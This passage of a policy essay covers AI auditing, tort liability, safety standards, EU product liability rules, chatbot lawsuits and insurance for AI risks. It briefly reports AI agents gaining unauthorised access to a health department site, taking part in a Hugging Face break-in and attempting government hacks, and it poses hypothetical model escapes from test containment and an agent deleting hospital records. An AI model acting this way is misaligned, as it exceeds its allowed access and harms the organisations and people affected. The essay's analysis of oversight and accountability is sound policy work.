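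BSA also doubts that the audits will remain voluntary in practice. If someone harmed by an AI system sues, SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not decisive in the case, provided the audit followed a standard "identified" through the law. Companies may therefore feel obliged to buy one as a defence. The law does not explain how a standard becomes "identified", and BSA is right that courts will struggle with this. But BSA had welcomed an amendment that stopped the state from writing the standards itself, and that amendment is one reason the law is so vague.

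The association recommends that companies run their own risk management programmes and assess the impact of high-risk systems, instead of having outside audits. These measures can help a company find problems it wants to fix, but not much if the company prefers not to look. Companies like that are the main reason to have auditors.

The industry was divided. OpenAI, which BSA lists as a member, supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

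### Levels of assurance

Even honest audits can differ greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to describe these differences. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, runs a non-profit organisation that promotes such audits.

The first level is a time-limited audit, similar to the outside testing that developers already commission. Auditors at higher levels get deeper access and can be more certain of their conclusions. At the fourth level, they would check the developer continuously, using methods meant to work even if the developer tried to deceive them. That might be enough to verify an international agreement on AI, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at this level.

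A level describes how confident an auditor can be, not how well the developer did. The levels would at least make it harder for a company to present a few weeks of testing as a full examination. The PIP certificate would have been less reassuring with a label explaining that the inspectors announced their visits and did not test the silicone.

The scale would also help readers interpret METR and Redwood Research's limited review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

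Few non-profit organisations could easily spend $400,000 on one investigation, so by providing free credits, the company under review also determined how much of the investigation METR could afford. Free credits are not a fee, and they don't show that METR was lenient. Relying on a related model is a separate weakness, since it might miss the same things as the models it was examining. An independent fund and a choice of models from other developers would reduce both problems.

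Assurance levels do not specify who picks the auditor, and that choice may matter more when the auditor has deeper access. An auditor that has spent months inside a developer will understand it better than any newcomer, but will also lose more if the developer ends the relationship.

### The proposed industry body

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, as Thomas did in his plan for the Frontier Model Forum.

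Such a body could remove the auditor's fear of losing a client. If every developer had to submit its models to the same testers, none could look for more lenient ones. The developers would presumably still pay, but through a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. This should make the testers more independent than auditors hired by individual developers, including those promised under the White House accord.

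The developers might instead act together to influence the body. They could appoint its directors, supply most of its experts and agree on tests they all expected to pass. American brokers have less freedom to do this because the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve their self-regulator's rules. The AI body would need a public overseer with similar powers, and it is not clear which agency would take that role.

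Elon Musk has proposed that the leading developers, including several in China, test one another's models. Rivals have the skills and equipment to do this, and they benefit if a competitor's release is delayed. They would therefore be less likely than a paid auditor to overlook a fault, but more likely to exaggerate one. They might also go easy on each other to avoid retaliation. Accounting firms ran the same risk when they reviewed one another before Enron collapsed.

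OpenAI supports another approach, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This would help most with access, since evaluators could watch a model during development rather than depend on a short visit. But if developers could choose and replace the evaluators, they would keep much of the influence that plants in Gujarat had over their auditors.

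Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She also wants standards for measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to correct what the testers find. Developers could create such a duty without waiting for Congress by signing a contract that let the industry body delay a release or impose a fine. The contract would have to comply with competition law and prevent any company from withdrawing just after failing a test.

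## Liability, insurance and the legal weight of a safety standard

A developer with no auditor or regulator can still be sued if its model harms someone. Liability does not depend on what the developer signed or promised. But a judge deciding whether the developer was careless needs something to compare its conduct with, and a published safety standard is an obvious choice, even if no authority has ever enforced it.

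### Negligence, defects and strict liability

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to tidy its files, the agent deletes some patients' records, and one patient receives the wrong drug as a result. That patient could sue the agent's developer for negligence, for selling a defective product or, in some circumstances, under strict liability.

In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, for example in testing the agent before selling it. A developer that did is not liable for negligence, even if the agent turned out to be dangerous.

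In a product liability claim, the court examines the agent itself. American courts recognise defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. To decide whether a design is defective, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design, such as an agent that checks with a person before it deletes anything, would have been safer at an acceptable cost. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

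Strict liability in its fullest form covers activities like blasting, which remain dangerous however carefully people do them. Under it, an AI developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken every sensible precaution and no safer design existed. Courts still have to decide which activities count, and American courts usually ask whether the activity is highly dangerous even with reasonable care and whether it is uncommon. Letting a model practise hacking without its usual safeguards is more likely to meet both tests than selling office software, which meets neither.

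### Learned Hand's formula

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and it sank with a cargo of flour. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner has to take a precaution if

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm (in the compliance calculation, L stood for a company's other losses). Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so a precaution's burden is best compared with the expected harm it prevents.

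Suppose a developer is about to test a model's hacking ability, and there is a 2% chance that the model will escape and do $20 million of damage to another company. The developer could pay for an independent check of the test environment and then for a second containment system.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of escape | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check | $200,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | $300,000 |
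| Second containment system | $1 million | Falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | $80,000 |

The developer would be negligent under Hand's formula if it skipped the check, but not if it skipped the second system. If an escape could do $1 billion of damage, the second system would prevent $4 million of expected harm, and skipping it would be negligent too.

A court can apply the formula to any technology, but someone has to supply the numbers. The check is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of escape by more than one percentage point, and experts could easily disagree about whether it does. Courts rarely do the arithmetic and are more likely to ask what other careful companies do, which is how a voluntary standard becomes important in a lawsuit.

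### The T.J. Hooper

Following the industry's usual practice is not a complete defence. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when they met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied them.

Hand also wrote this decision, which found the tugs' owner liable in 1932. He wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A radio receiver was cheap, and the weather warnings would have sent a careful captain to shelter.

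*The T.J. Hooper* makes it harder for AI developers to defend themselves by arguing that their competitors were no more careful. In a negligence case, OpenAI's reply to California that every major lab had identified the same challenge would help to show that containment is difficult, but it would not settle whether OpenAI had been careful enough. The precedent would most hurt a developer that had skipped an easy precaution, such as checking the internet connections before a test.

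A court can find that all developers did too little, which partly answers the worry that they could relax their standards together. But a developer may learn what it should have done only after the harm has occurred. That was easier to accept for a cheap radio set than it would be for an AI safeguard whose value is still in dispute.

### What a standard can do in a lawsuit

A standard can have several legal effects, depending on who wrote it and what legislators have attached to it.

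| Legal effect | If the developer followed the standard | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | This helps the developer, but the court can find the standard too lax | This helps the victim, but the developer can argue that its own method was as safe |
| Safety rule in a statute | The developer can usually still be negligent | In many American states, an unexcused breach proves negligence or creates a presumption of it |
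| Presumption of care | The court assumes that the developer was careful until someone shows otherwise | The court decides in the ordinary way |
| Safe harbour | The developer escapes some liability or penalty, even if it was careless | It loses the protection but is not automatically liable |

Under the rule of negligence per se, violating a safety statute can itself count as negligence. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a New York court applied this rule to driving a buggy at night without the lights the law required. The victim must normally show that the statute was meant to prevent this kind of accident and to protect people like the victim. That could be difficult with California's SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report information. A family could prove that a developer had failed to publish a risk assessment and still struggle to show that publication would have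 prevented the injury.

A developer's own safety framework normally counts only as evidence of what reasonable care required. If the developer promised a test and skipped it, a jury may well conclude that the test was reasonable and affordable. But many courts refuse to treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard of care, because that could discourage companies from adopting strict ones.

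Safe harbours reward companies for adopting a standard. Since 2018, an Ohio company whose cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework has had a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. But a company with weak security may earn this protection through good paperwork. American medical device makers have even stronger protection from many lawsuits under state law, but only for devices that the Food and Drug Administration has itself examined in its most rigorous review, and no agency examines AI models in this way.

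### The NIST framework in Texas and Colorado

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Texas and Colorado both gave the framework legal weight, though Colorado has since reversed that decision.

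The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in effect since January 2026, forbids practices such as developing an AI system intended to encourage suicide or crime. Substantial compliance with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework gives a company a defence only if it also discovers its own violation through an internal review.

The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls this defence "self-discovery". A company can also use the defence if it finds the violation through outside feedback or red-teaming, in which case it does not need to follow any framework. The NIST framework therefore has less weight in Texas than the phrase "safe harbour" suggests. Rewarding companies for looking for violations is sensible, although this clause does not itself require them to fix what they find.

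Texas gives violators a separate 60-day period to correct a problem before the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty for a violation that cannot be corrected is $200,000, plus up to $40,000 a day if it continues. The law also presumes that companies used reasonable care, but this should matter little because most of the law's prohibitions concern what a company intended. The law's defences apply only to the attorney general's lawsuits. A bereaved family could still sue for negligence, and the company could offer its NIST programme only as evidence.

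Colorado originally went further. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required courts to presume that a developer had used reasonable care if it complied with the act and the attorney general's rules. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies using AI for important decisions could have shown reasonable care with a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework.

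The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces that law from 1 January 2027. The legislature dropped the duties to manage risk and, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), gave companies 60 days to correct violations in place of the old defence. The attorney general can skip this period for companies that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The provision for this period expires in 2030.

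The new Colorado act states that complying with it "is not a defense" to breaking any other law. If a hiring tool discriminates illegally, a court will divide the fault between the tool's developer and the employer. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own violations to the other, but both can buy insurance. A company that follows the NIST framework will still have useful evidence that it was careful, but Colorado will no longer give that evidence special weight.

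### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has had common rules on compensation for defective products since 1985 and updated them with a new directive in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

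Anyone who sells an app or AI tool commercially will then be liable without fault, which *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) compares to the liability of a kettle manufacturer. Sellers can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update as long as they still control the software. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, considers the directive more relevant than the AI Act for small companies that build their own software.

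Even when liability does not depend on fault, the developer pays only if the victim shows that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is another open duty. But the directive helps victims who cannot see inside the product.

A health app advises a man to halve his heart medicine, and he has a stroke. His medical records and a copy of the conversation make his claim plausible, so a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. It presumes the same if the app did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the man establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the stroke if a stroke is typical of that kind of defect.

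The court can even presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the man shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by proving that the man had stopped taking the medicine a week earlier. Even so, the disclosure rule gives developers a stronger reason to keep proper test records than most voluntary standards do.

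The presumption based on safety requirements links liability to the AI Act, because a victim who proves that a high-risk system broke the Act could use the breach to establish a defect. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so victims will have fewer mandatory requirements to cite in the directive's first year. A developer that follows a harmonised standard such as EN 18286 will have good evidence, but it can still be liable if its product is unsafe.

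Developers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. This could matter for AI models, whose developers often find new behaviour after release. The test is objective, however, so a developer cannot plead ignorance if researchers elsewhere had already described the problem.

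A chatbot's developer might also argue that a harmful answer is information, which is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper defective. A court could treat a chatbot differently, because software that composes advice for one person does more than carry a columnist's text. The new directive doesn't clearly settle the point.

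Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover money an AI agent loses for a customer. As a company, Hugging Face could not have claimed under it.

Each member state must also write the directive into its own law. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Victims cannot normally enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so Austrians may have to wait for the national law.

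### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It covered fault-based claims, which national law governs, and would have made it easier to show that a developer's breach of duty had led to a harmful output. It could have helped companies and others recover losses that the Product Liability Directive does not cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

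The break-ins of summer 2026 revived the argument. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed supporters of new legislation about the gaps left by the withdrawal and who should answer for harm during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that usually support the Commission's president split over the question when Parliament debated it in October.

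Socialist and Green members wanted developers to be liable like other manufacturers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a law that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mostly creates duties towards regulators. Fines under it go to public budgets, so if an escaped model damaged a company's systems, the company would still have to sue for compensation under national law.

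### American lawsuits over chatbots

In the United States, liability has so far developed mainly through lawsuits over chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never ruled on how safe the design should have been.

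The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and many similar cases have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported a mother's allegation in June 2026 that ChatGPT's design had led to her daughter's suicide. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that the chatbot designed a schedule for a woman to come off the medicine keeping her alive.

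OpenAI's most far-reaching defence appears in three cases over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss them in October 2026. It argued that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product. If the court accepts the second argument, the plaintiffs will lose their defect claims but could still try to prove negligence. A similar defect claim could be possible in Europe.

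One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She disputes OpenAI's argument that the First Amendment shields its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The plaintiffs in these cases can sue without a statute that regulates chatbots, but they need a court to decide what a reasonably safe chatbot would have done, such as ending the conversation or alerting a parent. With a published standard for conversations about suicide, a family could cite a breach and a developer would know beforehand what to build.

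### Florida's request to stop new models

A court can order a company to change its conduct as well as award damages for past harm. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how safe ChatGPT was, failed to warn the public and created a public nuisance. A federal judge returned the case to a Florida state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

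Later that month Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. He wants the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). His motion cites the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site, and attempted hacks of American government websites. It also alleges that OpenAI collects personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

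A Florida court can grant such an order only if the state is likely to win its case and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The order must also describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. "Independent guardrails" would be hard to describe, because somebody would have to choose an outside reviewer and decide what the reviewer should check. Florida has no established standard for this, so the judge would have to write one or leave it to the reviewer. An order to protect children would fit the complaint better than an order to stop developing new models.

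OpenAI told Walker and Lotz that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This position is self-interested, but an order against OpenAI alone would also give its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed the motion, and resumed training on 1 October.

Florida used OpenAI's own safety warnings as evidence (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). Courts should be able to see such warnings, but a developer's lawyers may respond by advising its staff to write fewer of them. American evidence law generally bars plaintiffs from proving negligence with safety improvements a company made after someone was harmed, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. There is no equally broad protection for publishing a frank report.

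### What lawsuits miss

A court may not be able to tell whether AI caused a particular harm. Suppose ten of 100 attempted poisonings would succeed without a chatbot's help, and 15 succeed with it. The chatbot caused five of the 15 poisonings, or a third. Civil courts usually require a victim to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the harm. If the court can't tell which five those were, every victim loses and the developer pays nothing. If 25 attempts succeeded with the chatbot's help, it would have caused 15 of them, or 60%. Every victim could then win, and the developer would pay even for the ten poisonings that would have happened anyway.

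The developer may also be unable to pay. Suppose it is worth $10 billion and each year has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year, so by Hand's formula the developer should buy a $50 million precaution that removes the risk. But it can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. A developer that cared only about profit would skip the precaution. Liability is therefore weakest against the catastrophes that many safety frameworks address.

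Some harms have no victim who is able or likely to sue. If AI-written propaganda slightly reduces trust in an election, no voter has a loss that a court could put a dollar value on. If a faulty shopping agent costs ten million people $2 each, the total loss is $20 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $2 unless a class action combines the claims. If a model escapes and harms nobody, nobody has an ordinary claim for damages, however alarming the escape was. State attorneys general can bring some of these cases, as California and Florida are trying to do with public nuisance law.

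Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts impose strict liability on the most dangerous AI development. He would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers would pay for the larger risk while they still had the money. He would also require them to carry insurance. The hard part would be estimating how close a small accident came to being a catastrophe. Stanciuc reports that Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

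### How insurers could enforce a standard

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect the developer, refuse to cover it or charge it more. Nuclear plants, for example, paid less for insurance if their industry institute gave them good grades. If a set of tests costs a company $100,000 a year and lowers its annual premium from $500,000 to $350,000, the company saves $50,000 a year by running them, so it has a reason to do so even if no regulator requires it.

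Cybersecurity offers a recent example. As ransomware claims rose, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, alleging that the company had falsely stated that it used this protection. The company agreed to the cancellation. The requirement was specific, the company had signed a statement about it, and the insurer could withdraw its cover. But Travelers discovered the problem only after a ransomware attack. Cancelling a policy can also leave victims unpaid if the company has little money of its own.

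Insurers have been cautious about AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Insurers can use them to stop a company's general liability policy from covering injuries, property damage and other harms arising from generative AI. A blanket exclusion does nothing to enforce a safety standard, because companies lose their cover however careful they are.

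Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with Lloyd's insurers in 2025 that can pay when an AI product performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up whose founders include a former Anthropic employee, ties insurance most closely to a standard. It publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, has auditors test agents against it, and arranges insurance for companies that pass. The company has a reason to make the standard easy, because it needs to sell policies, but also a reason to keep it strict, because it needs to avoid claims.

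These products suit companies that use or sell AI tools better than they suit frontier developers. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, will pay an average of $10 million a year whether or not their accidents are independent. If they are independent, the insurer will almost never pay more than $20 million in a year. If all the clients rely on the same model and its failure hits them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. An insurer with $100 million in reserve would survive the independent accidents but be ruined by the shared one.

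The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. A developer that pays its own claims has no insurer checking its safeguards. Legislators could require a minimum amount of cover, as they do for drivers, but they would first have to find insurers willing to sell it. They would probably also need the government to pay for losses above some limit. Otherwise an insurer would have little financial reason to worry about harm larger than the policy it had sold.
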